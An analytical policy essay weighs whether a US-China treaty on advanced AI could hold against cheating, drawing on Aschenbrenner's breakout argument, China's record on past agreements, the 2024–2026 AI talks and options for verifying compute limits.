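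A better government in Beijing would solve the problem of bad faith, and Washington can at least vouch for its own intentions. But the risk of breakout would be just as great with a democratic China. Harris and Harris mostly argue from bad faith. Aschenbrenner, who calls a safety treaty "fanciful," mostly argues from breakout, although his chapter portrays the Party as the villain.

### Aschenbrenner's breakout argument

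In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that an AI treaty will become politically possible just when cheating is most tempting. He expects governments to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only when they believe it is coming, and by then they will also believe that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Each government would also have reason to cheat first because it would fear that the other was about to. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, even though they posed a much easier problem.

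In a footnote he argues that the arms control of the 1980s is no precedent. American and Soviet negotiators cut their arsenals but left thousands of warheads on each side. Secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either government little, since the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because the first country to rebuild a handful could threaten everyone. He thinks fast-moving technology makes limits fragile in the same way, and cites the naval limits that followed the First World War. With AI, a secret crash program might take a cheater from equality to dominance within months. He describes the cheater as "a rogue upstart or a treaty-breaker" and does not single out China.

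Aschenbrenner's plan for a settlement assumes that the Party can keep a bargain. Once it is clear that the United States will decisively win the race, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and limits on who may have the technology. He expects them to agree because they will have no better option.

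The plan's weak point is the American promise, because a country with a decisive advantage could break its word without consequences, and Chinese leaders would know that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a preventive war is most plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Aschenbrenner sees part of this danger, since he expects a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before the lead becomes irreversible. For the plan to work, Beijing would have to be sure it had lost but not be frightened into attacking, and then accept the kind of promise that Aschenbrenner says nobody should rely on.

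He says that leading first and setting terms afterward is "the path we took with nukes" and the only one that has worked. But American and Soviet diplomats wrote the nuclear nonproliferation treaty together, submitting identical drafts in August 1967, a few years before the Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles. The treaty is at least as good a precedent for two rivals making a bargain before either has won as it is for his approach.

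### When cheating pays

A made-up calculation shows what the breakout argument depends on. Suppose a government is deciding whether to cheat. Let p be the chance that the other side catches it in time to stop it, G what it gains if it is not caught, and L what it loses if it is. Cheating is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, so the agreement holds when:

p > G / (G + L)

| Illustration | G | L | Chance of detection must exceed |
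|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Enormous prize | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Enormous prize, heavy penalty | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first two rows differ only in the size of the prize, but inspectors who are good enough for the smaller prize are nowhere near good enough for the larger one. The formula applies equally to both countries. If superintelligence is worth 90 to Beijing, it is presumably worth about as much to Washington, and Chinese inspectors would need the same 90 percent.

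The advocates can fairly reply that p differs between the two countries. A secret American program would have to get past reporters, Congress and disgruntled employees, while a secret Chinese one would face far fewer such obstacles. This difference in secrecy is a good reason to worry more about Chinese cheating, but it would be one even if Chinese and American leaders were equally honest.

The gain of 90 also depends on the cheater being able to control what it builds. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it can't, in which case it would lose 100. Its expected gain from undetected cheating is then 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100, or 14, and the chance of detection needs to exceed only 14/24, about 58 percent, to deter it. Aschenbrenner expects governments that understand superintelligence to focus mainly on what they could gain from it. If they also believed the warnings about losing control,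 they would have much less reason to cheat.

### China's record on agreements

The bad-faith argument requires evidence that Beijing breaks agreements more readily than its incentives would predict. Beijing's record on four kinds of commitment is a reasonable sample.

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported the following June that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. Much of the fall came before the agreement, though, and FireEye partly credited American pressure and a reorganization of the Chinese military. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.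 Beijing denies this. The agreement never covered spying for national security, so a Chinese agency that stole an AI model for the army would not have broken it.

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and promised to cut tariffs, open its markets and report its subsidies. It cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to under 10 percent, but was much slower to keep other promises. It had promised to let foreign companies process card payments by the end of 2006, but the first, American Express, did not start until 2020, eight years after the United States won a ruling on the matter. It filed its first report on subsidies in 2006, but left out local government subsidies for another ten years. American trade officials call the overall record poor, while Beijing says it has kept all its promises. Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found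 in 2018 that China had usually changed its policies when it lost a case, though often by no more than it had to.

The United States, for its part, blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. When a WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, the United States appealed, although there were still too few judges to hear the appeal.

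Hong Kong is the most damaging example in Beijing's record of keeping agreements. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the territory would keep its freedoms, its courts and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law without consulting Hong Kong's legislature, and the next year it cut the share of directly elected seats from half to less than a quarter. Britain declared China to be in "ongoing non-compliance." Chinese officials say that Hong Kong is an internal matter, and in 2017 one called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance. Britain saw the breach at once but could do nothing to stop it. Detecting a breach of an AI agreement would be useless too, unless the other parties could penalize the violator and stop it from keeping what it gained.

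China's record on arms control is mixed. In 1992 China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and the next year Washington imposed sanctions over missile parts that Chinese companies had shipped to Pakistan. Beijing denied breaking its promise. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production sites and has since accepted hundreds of inspections, although American officials still question whether its declarations are complete. China and the United States both signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and neither has ratified it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organization that runs the global monitoring network said it had recorded nothing it could identify as a nuclear explosion.

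China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up troubled Harris and Harris, but Beijing may now be more willing to talk. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms at their first three-way meeting. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) describes the meeting as either a possible turning point or a photo opportunity.

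The United States more often leaves agreements openly. It left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. It had accused Russia of violating the intermediate-range missile treaty, but when it left the Iran deal, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Leaving openly is more honest than cheating, and notice gives others time to react. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval limits that Aschenbrenner cites. With AI, however, most of the race might take place within a six-month notice period. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether later presidents would keep an American promise.

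Beijing seems to have kept its commitments best where outsiders could check them, as with tariffs and chemical plants, and worst where outsiders could not see clearly or could not respond. Four areas are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that Beijing responds to incentives and that its promises are unreliable without them. An American negotiator should take that seriously, but it is a much weaker charge than saying Beijing would break any agreement it signed.

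### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks.

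That November, in Lima, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave anything up, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and they arranged no way to verify compliance.

China also gives up little by making its broader proposals. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were enough, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Many UN members are friendly to China. Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference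 in Shanghai in July. China has been more selective about what it signs. At the Paris summit in 2025 it endorsed a statement on AI that the United States refused to endorse, but in Seoul in 2024 it declined to endorse guidelines on military AI that the United States supported.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. These would be the first under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place in New York on the weekend of September 19 and 20, as one item in a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry confirmed this four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents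 that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)).

Later that week, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

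Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the negotiators should agree on what counts as a serious risk and as a severe loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It did not say what the penalties should be, but a state-run account would be unlikely to call for any if officials had ruled them out. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

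Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed on "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If so, this goes much further than the promise in Lima. In a war over Taiwan, a navy might gain important seconds if its missile defenses could fire without a person's approval, and no inspector could easily tell whether its software still required that approval.

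At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips, a move that analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw as a test of the détente. The officials' November round had not yet taken place on November 24, when Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the officials met before the month ended.

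The incident channel will be a modest test of whether Beijing keeps its word, and the precedent is discouraging. International health rules require governments to tell the World Health Organization about a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, from a statement on the city health commission's website. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome within days, but the authorities shared it only after a Chinese scientist published it on January 11. Beijing maintains that it acted openly and promptly. An AI accident would be similarly embarrassing, and reporting it might also reveal what a laboratory could do.

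Even so, the talks may be useful to people who do not trust Beijing at all. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said Washington could use the talks to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can test models and set thresholds.

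### From trust to detection

None of these agreements includes inspections. With good enough inspections, an AI agreement would depend on whether anyone would catch Beijing cheating in time, rather than on whether Beijing is honest. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. They therefore let inspectors watch the destruction, and each stationed a team outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

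How well this would work for AI depends on what the agreement forbids.

| Rule | How the other side could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| No data centers above a certain size | Satellite images, electricity use, construction records | Chips spread among many ordinary sites |
| A limit on the number of advanced chips | Factory records and counts on site | Smuggled chips, or false records |
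| No training runs above a certain size | Logs kept by the chips themselves | Undeclared chips, and methods that need less computing |
| No use of AI to speed up AI research | Inspectors and informants inside the labs | Most of it |

Large construction is the easiest thing to see. Aschenbrenner expects the trillion-dollar cluster he forecasts to need 100 gigawatts of power, and Harris and Harris's sources doubted that the United States could hide a superintelligence project's energy use. If a cheater had to build something that size, p could be very high.

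The chips are harder to track. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factory. But American export controls have pushed China to make more of its own chips, and outsiders know less about those than about chips from Taiwan. The controls may slow China down while making a future limit harder to check.

Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. A data center could switch within hours from answering customers' questions to running AI systems that do research, without a satellite detecting the change. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and test whether their snapshots matched the record.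 This could expose false claims about how declared chips were used, but it would not find undeclared chips. Each government would also have to install the system and trust that the other had not tampered with it.

A limit on computing power that is safe this year may also be too generous once better algorithms let developers do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Inspectors who learned enough to verify a laboratory's work might learn enough to copy it, so Americans who believe that Chinese spies are already inside their labs would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors.

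A ban on using AI to speed up AI research is the rule that matters most to Aschenbrenner, because he expects that speedup to make a lead of months decisive. It is also the rule that inspectors are least able to check. An agreement could address this by keeping data centers too small for such research to accelerate uncontrollably, so that anyone cheating would first have to build something visible. But Google alone has about five times as much AI computing power as all of China, so a limit that low would require the United States to shut down or divide up far more computing power than China would.
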